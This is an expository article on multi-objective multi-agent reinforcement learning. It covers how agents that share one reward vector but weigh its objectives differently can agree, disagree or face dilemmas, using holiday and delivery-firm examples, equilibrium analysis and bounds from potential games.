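# Cooperation between agents that share a vector-valued reward but weigh its objectives differently

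## The setting: one reward vector, several sets of priorities

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error. It acts, its environment returns a number that scores the result, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. In multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment, and the score is a list of numbers, one for each objective, such as speed, cost or safety. Even when the agents all receive the same list, they can disagree about which possible list is best.

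The survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a group of friends choosing a holiday. The friends leave the decision to software agents, one for each friend. The friends agree on what counts: low cost, a short distance from the hotel to the beach, many hours of sun, and plenty of museums and other cultural sights within 20 kilometres. Since they travel together, they all get the same price, beach, weather and museums. But one friend would trade all the museums for a better beach, and another would do the reverse. According to the survey, the decision may be hard only because of this difference.

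The friends' four criteria are the *objectives*. The list of scores that everyone receives is the *shared reward vector* (mostly called "team reward" in the literature). Each agent follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing its actions, and the agents' policies together form the *joint policy*. The *value vector* of a joint policy, written V, is the total reward it earns on average for each objective. A *utility function* is one agent's rule for turning a value vector into a single number that measures how good it is for that agent. In the simplest case, this number is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and the agent's *preference weights* are non-negative and sum to one.

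In an invented example, Ana weights cheapness, beach, sun and museums at 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, while Ben weights them at 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. They have five places to choose from, each scored on these four objectives from 0 to 10, where higher is better.

| Place | Cheapness, beach, sun, museums | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | (4, 9, 8, 1) | 6.9 | 3.1 | 10.0 |
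| City | (5, 2, 5, 9) | 4.2 | 7.1 | 11.3 |
| Town | (5, 6, 6, 6) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| Resort | (3, 8, 8, 1) | 6.3 | 2.8 | 9.1 |
| Hut | (10, 0, 2, 0) | 2.6 | 2.2 | 4.8 |

Each row has one vector and two opinions of it. Ana wants the Coast and Ben wants the City.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) lists several reasons not to collapse the reward vector into a single number at the start, even with one agent. Engineers who choose the formula for combining the rewards are guessing at other people's preferences, and they usually adjust it by trial and error until the behaviour looks acceptable. The single number also explains little afterwards. If a robot breaks a vase, the number shows only that swerving would have reduced "value" by some amount, while a vector would show that swerving slightly raised the chance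 of bumping into the dog. People's preferences also change. A more basic obstacle with Ana and Ben is that no single formula states both of their preferences.

### The formal model

The general model is the *multi-objective stochastic game*. It has at least two agents and at least two objectives, and four ingredients:

- a set of states S that the environment can be in;
- a set of joint actions A, where a joint action names one action for every agent;
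- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state after a joint action;
- a reward function Rᵢ for each agent i, which returns one number per objective at every step.

In a shared-reward problem the reward functions coincide, R₁ = … = Rₙ = R.

Agent i's policy πᵢ gives the probability of each of its actions in each state, and the joint policy is π = (π₁, …, πₙ). One run of the joint policy produces a sequence of reward vectors r₀, r₁, r₂, …. Their discounted sum is the return, ρ = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. The return varies between runs by chance, and the value vector is the expected return, V = E[ρ].

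Agent i has preference weights wᵢ, and its utility is uᵢ(V) = wᵢ·V, the sum of the objectives' values, each multiplied by the agent's weight for it. All agents share the same V, so their utilities can differ only because their weights do.

In a second example from the survey, the agents' reward vectors can differ. Two commuters each choose between a taxi, with a fare of 20 and a travel time of 10, and a train, with a fare of 5 and a travel time of 30. If both take the taxi, they split the fare and pay 10 each. If one takes the taxi and the other the train, the first pays 20 and arrives sooner, while the second pays 5 and arrives later. The commuters therefore have individual reward vectors, even though both care about the same two objectives, fare and travel time.

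With a single state and a single decision, the model reduces to a simpler one, the *multi-objective normal-form game*, which is essentially a payoff table with vectors in the cells. Most of the equilibrium theory concerns this case. The model becomes harder when each agent has only local observations of the state. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) uses this version, with one vector-valued reward for the whole team. V has the same meaning in all of these models.

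Linear utility is a strong assumption. It fits well when the objectives are resources with market prices, which then serve as the weights, but badly when an agent needs a minimum of something, for instance when a holiday over budget is worth nothing however sunny it is. Rădulescu and colleagues therefore generally require only that utility be *monotonically increasing*, meaning that more of one objective, with no less of the others, never makes an agent worse off.

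### Averages or single runs

A utility function can be applied to the average return vector over many runs or to the return vector of each run separately. In their survey, Hayes and colleagues explain the choice with a daily journey. A traveller may want time, cost and comfort to balance out over a longer period or on every single trip. For example, some commuters have a monthly budget and want to be on time for at least 75% of their trips, while others cannot be late on any day.

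Under *scalarised expected returns* (SER), the agent averages its returns over runs and then applies its utility function, which gives u(E[ρ]). Under *expected scalarised returns* (ESR), it applies the function to the return from each run and then averages the results, which gives E[u(ρ)].

The two can rank joint policies in opposite orders. Suppose the friends go away every year and only sun and museums matter. One friend thinks a holiday is only as good as its weaker side, so her utility is the lower of the two scores. Under one joint policy, the friends toss a coin each year to choose between a seaside village with scores (10, 0) and an old city with scores (0, 10). Under the other, they book a place with scores (4, 4) every year.

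Under SER, the coin toss has an average vector of (5, 5) and so a utility of 5, which is higher than the alternative's 4. Under ESR, each possible trip from the coin toss has a utility of 0 because one side is always missing, so the average utility is 0, which is lower than 4. The ranking changes even though her tastes and the holidays stay the same.

This cannot happen with linear utility. If the friend instead has weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the seaside trip is worth 7 and the city trip 3, which averages to 5. The average vector (5, 5) is also worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 5. In general, E[w·ρ] = w·E[ρ] = w·V, because taking a weighted sum with fixed weights gives the same result before or after averaging. So we can drop the distinction when all agents have preference weights.

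Elsewhere the choice of criterion matters a good deal. The survey found that game theorists working on multi-objective problems mostly assumed ESR, while planning and reinforcement learning researchers assumed SER almost exclusively. Results for one criterion do not always hold for the other. *A Utility-Based Perspective on Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, 2020) presents a small game with a shared vector and non-linear utilities that has no Nash equilibrium under SER. Teammates may also use different criteria, as when one friend judges the whole decade of trips and another judges each trip separately. *MOMAland* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024), a set of test environments for the field, describes work on such mixed groups as extremely limited.

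### Dominated policies and coverage sets

One joint policy *Pareto-dominates* another when its value vector is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. In the table, the Coast dominates the Resort because it is cheaper, has a better beach, and ties on sun and museums. No friend with a monotonically increasing utility function can prefer the Resort, whatever her weights.

Pareto dominance compares options on each objective and ignores what the agents want. No place dominates the Hut, because none is as cheap, yet Ana and Ben both prefer every other place on the list. A joint policy can therefore be Pareto-optimal and still be a poor choice for every agent.

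A *coverage set* is a set of joint policies that contains a best one for every utility function under consideration. If we consider only Ana's and Ben's functions, the Coast and the City suffice. If we consider all linear functions, the result is a *convex coverage set*, which here consists of the Coast, the City, the Town and the Hut. The Town is included because it is the best place under some weights, such as those halfway between Ana's and Ben's.

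The survey suggests that agents with different utilities could compute a coverage set and then negotiate over its members. If they built the set only from their own two utility functions, it would leave out the Town, the obvious compromise. A coverage set used for negotiation therefore has to cover more preferences than the agents hold.

For all monotonically increasing functions, the analogue is the *Pareto coverage set*, which keeps a representative of every undominated value vector and can be larger than the convex coverage set. For example, the middling place with scores (4, 4) is dominated by neither the seaside village with (10, 0) nor the old city with (0, 10), so it belongs to the Pareto coverage set. It does not belong to the convex one, because a linear agent with weights w and 1 − w values it at 4 and the better of the other two at the larger of 10w and 10(1 − w), which is at least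 5. If the agents may toss coins and judge by averages, the convex set is sufficient, since a coin toss between the village and the city averages (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). Under ESR the convex set may not be sufficient, and in 2019 the survey reported no known research on constructing coverage sets for that case.

The survey reports that Pareto coverage sets typically grow much faster with the number of agents than convex ones do, which is the other reason it matters which set one needs.

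### Where the question sits in the field

Rădulescu and colleagues sort multi-objective problems with several agents by whether the agents share a reward vector or receive individual ones, and by whose utility counts. Under *team utility*, all agents serve one interest, like a company's staff or a football team. Under *individual utility*, each agent pursues its own. Under *social choice*, the agents still have their own utilities, but someone outside the system wants an outcome that is good for the group. The survey matches each combination with the kinds of solution that suit it.

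| | Team utility | Individual utility | Social choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward vector | Coverage sets | Coverage sets with negotiation; equilibria and other forms of stability | Mechanism design |
| Individual reward vectors | Treated as individual utility | Equilibria and other forms of stability; coverage sets as best responses | Mechanism design |

*Mechanism design* means setting up payments so that the agents have no reason to lie about their preferences. The lower left cell has no solution of its own. Agents with identical utility functions still get different utilities when they apply them to different vectors, so the survey counts such problems under individual utility.

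The friends belong in the top row, in the column for individual utility. So does another of the survey's examples, an online role-playing game in which a team goes on many quests together. Every member can expect the same experience points, currency and gear from a quest, but the players value these differently, so they favour different quests. If somebody outside the group wants the friends' holiday to be fair, the problem belongs one column to the right.

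Published work is spread very unevenly over this table. The combination of shared reward and team utility was "the most common case by far" in 2019. In the neighbouring cell, shared reward with individual utilities, the survey's review of algorithms and applications lists two works. Aoki, Kimura and Kobayashi (2004) modelled a multi-stage flow system in which every service centre is an agent. Lee (2012) modelled a reservoir's watershed, where the players bargain in rounds over economic gain and environmental damage until they reach an equilibrium. In both, each agent represents one objective and so puts all its preference weight on it. Neither work deals with agents like Ana and Ben, who care about every objective to different degrees. The survey also discusses a coalition game by Igarashi and Roijers in which members share a vector and value it differently, but does not count it in this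 class.

Later publications have not changed this much. Felten and colleagues reuse the same classification and say that decision problems with both several agents and several objectives have "not received much attention". Their library offers more than ten environments, many of which can give all agents the same reward vector, but its baseline experiments don't test agents that share a vector and weigh its objectives differently. In one experiment, 50 or 100 simulated tourists spread themselves over the sections of a beach, with crowding and diversity as the objectives. In one version, all the tourists receive the reward vector of the entire beach, but they also all give each objective a weight of 0.5.

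A year later Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity*, wrote that optimisation with individual utility functions "remains unsolved", before proposing a method of their own. They meant the whole class, with shared and with individual rewards. Xia and Herrmann, writing in October 2026, still call the combined field "comparatively under-explored". Their own paper is easy to misclassify. Each agent has its own preference weights and all receive one vector, which seems to match the friends' situation. But the paper belongs under team utility, because the training procedure learns those weights as a means of raising a single team score and they play no part in judging the result.

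### What it means to cooperate

Part of the difficulty is that "cooperative" has more than one meaning. In reinforcement learning, a problem is cooperative when all agents have the same reward function, which causes no confusion when the reward is a single number. Felten and colleagues extend this usage to shared vectors, calling the problem fully cooperative and the agents' incentives perfectly aligned. That description fits a team with one utility function, but not Ana and Ben. The survey more carefully says that a shared vector may look fully cooperative at first glance, but that whether it is depends on the utilities. In game theory, a cooperative game is one in which the players can make *binding agreements*, commitments to a joint policy that nobody can break, and the players typically have interests of their own.

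A modest standard for cooperation is that a group avoids outcomes that are worse for everyone than some other option. Ana and Ben fail it if they end up at the Resort, where both are worse off than at the Coast, and they fail it badly at the Hut. The Coast, the City and the Town all meet the standard, so it doesn't determine which of the three they should choose.

Another possible requirement is that the group settle on a joint policy that nobody will abandon. The usual test is the *Nash equilibrium*, a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own part alone. Suppose that Ana's and Ben's agents book separately, and that the trip falls through, scoring zero on every objective, unless both book the same place. Then any matching pair of bookings is an equilibrium, even two bookings for the Resort, because an agent that switched alone would lose the holiday. A stable joint policy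 can therefore waste something that all the members value. In other games, the outcome that everyone prefers is unstable because some agent would gain by deviating from it. The survey notes that negotiation can reach such outcomes if the agents are bound to follow through on what they agree.

The most demanding reading is that the group maximises some measure of its common good. A *social welfare function* provides this measure by scoring outcomes from the agents' utilities. If the function is a plain sum, the Town scores highest, at 11.6, although it is neither friend's favourite. This answer depends on more than the earlier ones do, because adding Ana's 5.8 to Ben's 5.8 assumes that a unit of utility means the same for both, and a different function can pick a different place. The function may also depend directly on the reward vector. In the survey's traffic example, welfare depends on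 how fairly waiting time at the lights is shared among the vehicles and on the level of pollution, whether or not any driver cares about pollution.

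## What sharing a reward vector guarantees, and what it does not

Ana and Ben disagree about the Coast and the City, but neither of them would argue for the Resort, which the Coast dominates. The same holds for any agents that share a reward vector. Suppose one joint policy has the value vector V, another has V′, and V Pareto-dominates V′. Then

uᵢ(V) ≥ uᵢ(V′) for every agent i,

as long as all the utility functions are monotonically increasing and the agents judge policies by their average returns (SER). The agents may differ in everything else, since they all compare the same two vectors.

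With preference weights, agent i's utility rises by wᵢ·(V − V′), a sum with no negative terms. The rise is strictly positive if the agent gives weight to at least one objective that improves. A friend who cares only about museums gains nothing from choosing the Coast over the Resort, since both score 1 for museums, but she has no reason to object either.

Agents do not have to reveal their weights, or even know them exactly, to rule out the Resort. In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, three agents bargain over possible outcomes. Rădulescu and colleagues argue that if every outcome had its own vector, the agents could drop the dominated outcomes and bargain over the rest. Xia and Herrmann likewise train one joint policy for each of several team preferences, then keep only the policies that no other policy dominates.

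### Why individual rewards are harder

When agents receive different reward vectors, they can disagree even about which outcomes are dominated. Suppose one of the two commuters takes the taxi and the other takes the train. Sharing the taxi would have halved the first commuter's fare for the same travel time, so this outcome is dominated for him and he would rule it out. The second commuter would keep it, because no other outcome would be faster without costing her more.

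Rădulescu and colleagues conclude in their survey that problems with individual rewards are "considerably more difficult to solve", and they consider how to extend coverage sets to individual rewards an open question. But they also count problems with individual utilities among the most difficult in their classification, whether or not the agents share a reward vector.

The guarantee can also fail under ESR, where agents that share every reward can still disagree about a dominated policy. A coin toss between the seaside village (10, 0) and the old city (0, 10) averages (5, 5), which dominates the middling place (4, 4). A friend with linear utility prefers the coin toss, whatever her weights, but a friend who judges each trip by the lower of its two rewards prefers the middling place.

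*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) and *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) use a stricter test for such cases, *first-order stochastic dominance*, which compares the whole distribution of returns. To pass, a policy must be at least as likely as its rival to exceed any given threshold. The coin toss fails because it never scores above 3 on both objectives at once, while the middling place always does. A policy that passes also has at least as high an average return, so the test generally eliminates fewer policies than Pareto dominance does. Agents with linear utility can ignore the problem, and the rest of this section assumes linear utility unless otherwise stated.

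### Any game can have a shared vector

We can infer little about agents' incentives from their agreement about dominated policies, because any ordinary game can be rewritten with a shared reward vector. If each agent i originally receives its own number uᵢ, we can give every agent the whole vector (u₁, …, uₙ) and have agent i put all its weight on entry i, which leaves everyone's incentives unchanged.

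Chess, for example, becomes a shared-reward problem if both players receive (1, −1) when White wins, (−1, 1) when Black wins and (0, 0) for a draw. The players agree about dominance because no outcome dominates another.

Rădulescu and colleagues write that when each agent has its own objective, the setting differs significantly from an ordinary game because the agents can care about each other's rewards and agree on which divisions are acceptable. At the very least, the agents could exclude dominated policies, so that they always help each other when doing so doesn't reduce their own reward. This assumes that each agent has some concern for the others. An agent that puts zero weight on its teammates' entries is indifferent to helping them, and will sacrifice any amount of their reward for a small gain of its own. Writing the rewards as one vector therefore doesn't make the agents altruistic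 unless their weights already do.

*Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* (Röpke, Groenland and colleagues, 2023) moves all the conflict between players into their utility functions. It defines an *identity game*, in which every player receives the same vector, made up of the probabilities with which the players choose their actions. For example, if one player picks evenly between two actions and the other picks with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, both receive (1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3). In a continuous game, players choose from a continuum of strategies, such as prices. The paper proves that any such game with convex strategy sets is equivalent to an identity game with suitable utility functions.

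The shared vector in an identity game only records what the players did. No outcome dominates another here either, because each player's probabilities sum to one, so one entry can rise only if another falls. The theorem does not fully settle the question for agents like Ana and Ben, because its utility functions need not be increasing or linear.

For linear utility, a short piece of algebra is enough. Let W be the matrix whose row i holds agent i's preference weights, so that a reward vector R gives the agents the utilities u = WR. Suppose there are as many objectives as agents and W is invertible. We can then choose any utilities we like for each joint action and set

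R = W⁻¹u.

This vector gives the agents the desired utilities, since WR = WW⁻¹u = u. This works even if every agent cares about every objective, as Ana and Ben do. It also works for multi-step problems if we apply the construction to the reward at each step, because weighting the objectives before or after discounting and averaging gives the same result.

Going in the other direction is simpler, because the weights and the shared vectors define an ordinary game in which agent i's payoffs are wᵢ·R. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) calls this the trade-off game. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) derives a similar equivalence for two players who meet repeatedly, where a player who maximises a weighted sum of both players' payoffs behaves like a selfish player in a game with modified payoffs.

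For two agents with weights (a, 1 − a) and (b, 1 − b), the matrix is invertible whenever a and b differ. The two entries of the shared vector are then

r₁ = [(1 − b)u₁ − (1 − a)u₂] / (a − b) and r₂ = [a·u₂ − b·u₁] / (a − b).

So with two agents and two objectives, if the agents' weights differ at all, we can produce any game by choosing the rewards.

### A prisoner's dilemma with one reward vector

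In an invented example, two agents run a delivery firm and receive the same two scores, for speed and for safety, measured against last year's results. Agent 1 gives speed a weight of 0.6 and safety 0.4, and agent 2 does the reverse. Each can cooperate by following a balanced plan or defect by prioritising the objective it weights more heavily.

We want the agents to face a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The usual payoffs are 5 for defecting alone, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. With these weights, the formulas above become r₁ = 3u₁ − 2u₂ and r₂ = 3u₂ − 2u₁, which give the following vectors.

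| Joint action | Shared vector (speed, safety) | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Only agent 2 defects | (−10, 15) | 0 | 5 |
| Only agent 1 defects | (15, −10) | 5 | 0 |
| Both defect | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

For instance, when agent 1 defects alone, its utility is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × (−10) = 5, and agent 2's is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × (−10) = 0.

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So agent 1 defects either way, and by symmetry so does agent 2. When they play once and cannot make binding commitments, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives the reward vector (1, 1).

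Both agents know that (3, 3) is faster and safer than (1, 1), but neither can move the firm there alone. If only agent 1 switches to cooperation, the firm ends up at (−10, 15), which is worse for agent 1. Rădulescu and colleagues warn in a footnote to their argument about shared rewards that a dominated policy can still be an equilibrium.

A notion of stability based on dominance does no better in this game. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) uses the *Pareto–Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can reach a dominating vector by changing only its own action. Mutual defection is such an equilibrium, because a lone switch leads to (−10, 15) or (15, −10), and neither dominates (1, 1). The other three joint actions are also equilibria, because any lone switch raises one score and lowers the other.

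*Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) gives a general result that explains this. A combination of strategies is a Pareto–Nash equilibrium exactly when it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium for some choice of the players' weights. We therefore need these agents' actual weights to find out which joint actions are stable for them.

Suppose both agents instead weight speed and safety at 0.5 each, and the vectors stay the same. Both agents now get 3 if they both cooperate, 2.5 if only one defects, and 1 if both defect. Each agent does better by cooperating, whether the other cooperates (3 against 2.5) or defects (2.5 against 1), so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. This is a *common-payoff game*, in which all agents receive the same single number.

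Similar weights arise when agents trade rewards. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) studies a contract under which each player keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the other n − 1 players. In the terms used here, each agent's reward is one objective, and each agent puts weight s on its own objective and (1 − s)/(n − 1) on each of the others. In one of the paper's two-player dilemmas, cooperation is dominant when s is below 3/4. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) applies the idea to games with many steps and notes that every agent maximises the team's total reward when s = 1/n, which for two agents means a weight of 0.5 on each objective.

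A threshold such as 3/4 applies only to a particular set of rewards. If the rewards can be anything, no value of s above 1/n is safe, because the weight matrix is invertible for every s except 1/n.

### What the construction needs

A shared reward vector can produce any set of utilities for n agents only if their weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no agent's weights are a linear combination of the others'. This requires at least n objectives. With more than n, many different reward vectors produce the same game.

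The rewards must also trade off steeply. Subtracting the two-agent formulas gives

r₁ − r₂ = (u₁ − u₂) / (a − b),

so the more alike the agents are, the further apart the two scores must be to create the same difference in utility. When each agent cares about only one objective, a − b is 1, and a lone defection by agent 1 needs the vector (5, 0). The delivery agents, with a − b = 0.2, need (15, −10). Agents with weights (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) need (127.5, −122.5) to face exactly the same dilemma.

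The obstacle does not depend on large numbers, because the scores can be rescaled without changing the agents' preferences. If we add 10 to every score in the delivery example and divide by 2.5, all the scores lie between 0 and 10. Mutual cooperation becomes (5.2, 5.2), mutual defection (4.4, 4.4), and a lone defection by agent 1 (10, 0). One agent can therefore move speed to the top of the scale and safety to the bottom by acting alone, while mutual cooperation improves on mutual defection by 0.8 points on each objective. For the agents with nearly equal weights, the same rescaling puts mutual cooperation at (5.02, 5.02) and mutual defection at (4.94, 4.94).

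So the dilemma can arise between very similar agents, but only in an environment where a single agent can greatly raise one objective while greatly lowering another. On a fixed scale, the agents also lose less from this particular dilemma as they become more alike. The construction proves that sharing a reward vector does not guarantee cooperation, but it gives no reason to think that most environments contain such a dilemma. A firm in which no single agent can severely damage safety for the sake of speed may well not have one.

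At the opposite extreme, some environments have no trade-offs between objectives. Whenever two joint policies have different value vectors, one dominates the other, so all agents with positive weights rank the policies identically, however much their weights differ. The policy they all rank first is an equilibrium, although they may still need to coordinate to reach it.

### How much easier sharing makes the problem

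Ruling out dominated policies is useful to agents that can make binding agreements. The delivery agents could rule out mutual defection and commit to (3, 3). They might still have to negotiate, because agent 1 prefers (15, −10) and agent 2 prefers (−10, 15), and neither of these is dominated. Without a binding agreement, or repeated play that lets each agent respond to the other's past behaviour, both agents defect, even though mutual defection is the only joint action they had ruled out.

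The survey's contrast with individual rewards also needs some care, because we can turn individual reward vectors into a shared one by joining them end to end. Both commuters would then receive four numbers, the first commuter's fare and time followed by the second's, and each would put zero weight on the other's half. They would now agree about dominance, as the guarantee requires, but none of the four outcomes would dominate another, so they could eliminate nothing. The first commuter had wanted to rule out the outcome with one taxi and one train, but it now stays because it gives the second commuter a cheap journey.

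The survey's claim is therefore strongest when many agents share only a few objectives. If the delivery firm has 100 agents with linear utilities and still only two scores, each agent's preferences depend only on its weight on speed. When the agents disagree about two joint policies, a single cut-off weight separates those who prefer one from those who prefer the other. An agent with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 has exactly the average of the original two agents' utilities, so it will support any change that both of them want. With individual rewards, the 100 agents' preferences can be unrelated.

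Having more agents than objectives rules out many games, but not the dilemma. If we add a third agent whose actions affect neither score, there are three agents and two objectives, and the first two agents still defect.

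## When differences in preference are small enough not to matter

With suitably chosen rewards, even a tiny difference in weights can produce a prisoner's dilemma. Usually, though, the problem determines the rewards, and we want to know how far apart the agents' weights can be before the difference changes what they do. In some environments, the weights can be very far apart without changing the agents' behavior.

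### Regions of agreement

Suppose a team can achieve three value vectors, A = (10, 0), B = (7, 6) and C = (0, 9). An agent that puts weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second values A at 10w, B at 6 + w, and C at 9 − 9w.

B is at least as good as A when 6 + w ≥ 10w, or w ≤ 2/3. It is at least as good as C when 6 + w ≥ 9 − 9w, or w ≥ 0.3. So every agent with a weight between 0.3 and 2/3 prefers B. An agent with a weight of 0.35 cares mainly about the second objective and an agent with a weight of 0.65 cares mainly about the first, but they have nothing to negotiate because both prefer B.

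They also have no reason to deviate. Any change an agent makes on its own still gives the team an attainable value vector, and B is already the best of these for every agent. The same is true of changes that several agents make together, as long as no agent can leave the team.

A value vector V is best for weights w when w·V ≥ w·V′ for every other attainable V′. Each of these inequalities is linear in w, so the weights that satisfy all of them form a convex region. A joint policy that is best for two agents is therefore best for any agent whose weights are a mixture of theirs. In a team of 100 agents with two objectives, we only have to check whether the policy is best for the two members with the most extreme weights.

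Ana's and Ben's weights are in different regions, since Ana wants the Coast and Ben wants the City. If we move in a straight line from Ana's weights to Ben's, the Town is the best place from about 29% to 55% of the way. Two friends whose weights both fall in that range would agree on the Town without discussion, even if their weights differed.

Agents with similar weights can still disagree. Among A, B and C, an agent with weight 0.66 prefers B and an agent with weight 0.67 prefers A, because the preference changes from B to A between those weights. The disagreement matters very little, since the second agent gets 6.70 from A and 6.67 from B.

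A region of agreement is sufficient for stability and is the easiest condition to check, but it is not necessary. When Ana's and Ben's agents had to book the same place or lose the holiday, every matching pair of bookings was an equilibrium.

### Sweeping the weights in the delivery firm

The delivery agents faced a prisoner's dilemma with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. We can keep their reward vectors and vary the weights. Let each agent put weight *a* on its favoured objective (speed for agent 1, safety for agent 2), where *a* ≥ 0.5.

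Mutual cooperation gives (3, 3), which is worth 3 to both agents whatever a is. If agent 1 defects alone, the vector is (15, −10), which it values at 15a − 10(1 − a) = 25a − 10. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium as long as 3 ≥ 25a − 10, or a ≤ 0.52.

The other threshold applies when an agent's partner defects. If agent 1 also defects, it gets 1. If it cooperates, the reward vector is (−10, 15), which it values at 15 − 25a. Defecting is at least as good when 1 ≥ 15 − 25a, or a ≥ 14/25 = 0.56. By symmetry, both thresholds also hold for agent 2.

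| Weight a | Both cooperate | Defect alone | Cooperate alone | Both defect | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Both cooperate |
| 0.54 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Exactly one defects |
| 0.60 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Both defect |

When a is between 0.52 and 0.56, the game is *chicken*. Each agent wants to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects. In two equilibria, exactly one agent defects, and the agents disagree about which of these is better. In a third, both randomise, each cooperating with probability 14 − 25a, which falls from 1 at the lower threshold to 0 at the upper one. At a = 0.54 this probability is one half, so a quarter of the time both defect, which is the worst outcome for each of them.

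Cooperation in this firm therefore breaks down early and in stages. The vector (3, 3) is the best of the four for weights on speed between 0.48 and 0.52, so 0.52 is also the edge of a region of agreement. That region is 0.04 wide, while B's region is about 0.37 wide.

### A bound on the gain from deviating

Most teams' weights will not all fit inside a single region. We can still limit how much an agent gains by deviating if the team starts from a joint policy that is best for the agents' average weights, w̄.

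Suppose agent i deviates from this policy and thereby changes the value vector by Δ. Its gain is

wᵢ·Δ = w̄·Δ + (wᵢ − w̄)·Δ.

The first term on the right cannot be positive, because the original policy was best for w̄. The second term is at most the sum, over all objectives, of the difference in weight times the size of the change. Hence

gain ≤ ‖wᵢ − w̄‖₁ × maxₖ |Δₖ|,

where ‖wᵢ − w̄‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the agent's weights and the average ones, and maxₖ |Δₖ| is the largest change in any objective.

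In the delivery firm with a = 0.6, the average weights are (0.5, 0.5), and mutual cooperation is best under these weights. Agent 1's weights differ from the average by 0.1 on each objective, so the distance is 0.2. If it defects, speed rises by 12 and safety falls by 13. The bound on its gain is 0.2 × 13 = 2.6, and the actual gain is 5 − 3 = 2.

A joint policy is called an *ε-equilibrium* if no agent can gain more than ε by deviating alone, so mutual cooperation is a 2-equilibrium here. The bound holds for any number of agents, objectives and steps, provided that utility is linear. With many steps, though, Δ is a change in the total reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, an objective's total can change by up to 100, so even a distance of 0.02 allows a gain of 2.

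We can tighten the bound a little. Both sets of weights sum to one, so a change that is equal on all objectives has the same value under both. Only the spread of the changes matters, so we can replace the bound with half the distance times the difference between the largest and smallest entries of Δ. For agent 1 this is 0.1 × (12 + 13) = 2.5.

The remaining 0.5 comes from the first term, w̄·Δ. At the average weights, a lone defection lowers utility from 3 to 2.5, so an agent gains from defecting only if its difference from those weights adds more than 0.5. It has no incentive to defect as long as (a − 0.5) × 25 ≤ 0.5, which again gives a ≤ 0.52. Whenever the team's best policy has such a margin over every deviation, it remains exactly stable under small enough differences in weights.

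### Where learning agents end up

An agent that changes its action for every gain, however small, can set off a chain of changes by the others. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) describes a two-player game in which players take turns improving their payoffs. They settle at an equilibrium if one particular payoff is slightly above zero, but cycle through all four joint actions forever if it is slightly below.

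This cannot happen in a *potential game*. When one agent in such a game changes its action, a single function shared by all the agents, the potential, changes by exactly as much as that agent's utility, so any agent that increases its own utility also increases the potential. The simplest case is a common-payoff game, where the potential is the common payoff.

Candogan and his co-authors define the distance δ between two games as the largest amount by which an agent's gain from changing only its own action can differ between them. They prove that if a game with h joint actions is within δ of a potential game, agents that improve their payoffs one at a time eventually stay among joint actions from which no agent can gain more than δh. In a potential game, the gains around any cycle of such changes sum to zero. In the nearby game, each gain differs by at most δ and a cycle has at most h steps,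 so the gains sum to at most δh, and no single gain can be larger than that.

The game played by a team with a shared reward vector is close to the common-payoff game in which everyone has the weights w̄, and the last section's deviation bound, taken over all deviations, limits δ. But h grows quickly. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, so δ has to be very small for the theorem to be of much use.

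Being close to a potential game also doesn't guarantee cooperation. The delivery firm is an exact potential game for every value of a. Its potential is 0 for mutual cooperation, 25a − 13 when one agent defects and 50a − 27 when both do. At a = 0.6 these are 0, 2 and 3, so each defection raises the potential and both agents move towards mutual defection. For cooperation, the potential itself has to be close to something the team wants to maximise, such as w̄·V.

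Even then, the agents can get stuck at a poor equilibrium, as two agents booking the Resort would. Candogan and colleagues have a stronger result for *logit response*, in which agents usually choose their best action but sometimes explore. As exploration becomes rare, the joint actions that remain in use have a potential within 4δ(h − 1) of the highest. Applied to the delivery firm and its average weights, this result guarantees mutual cooperation only when a is below about 0.502. The exact potential shows that cooperation survives up to 0.52, so the guarantee covers less than a tenth of the true range.

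### Problems with many steps

Potential games are harder to find when actions also affect future states, because the whole problem may not be a potential game even if the agents play one in every state. Playing one in every state is enough if the agents' actions don't influence the next state, which is one of the sufficient conditions in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

*Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore allows for an error. In an α-potential game, there is a single function whose change matches, to within α, the change in any agent's long-run value when that agent alone changes its policy. A joint policy that maximises this function is an α-equilibrium. Every game with finitely many states and actions is an α-potential game for some α, so the classification is informative only when α is small.

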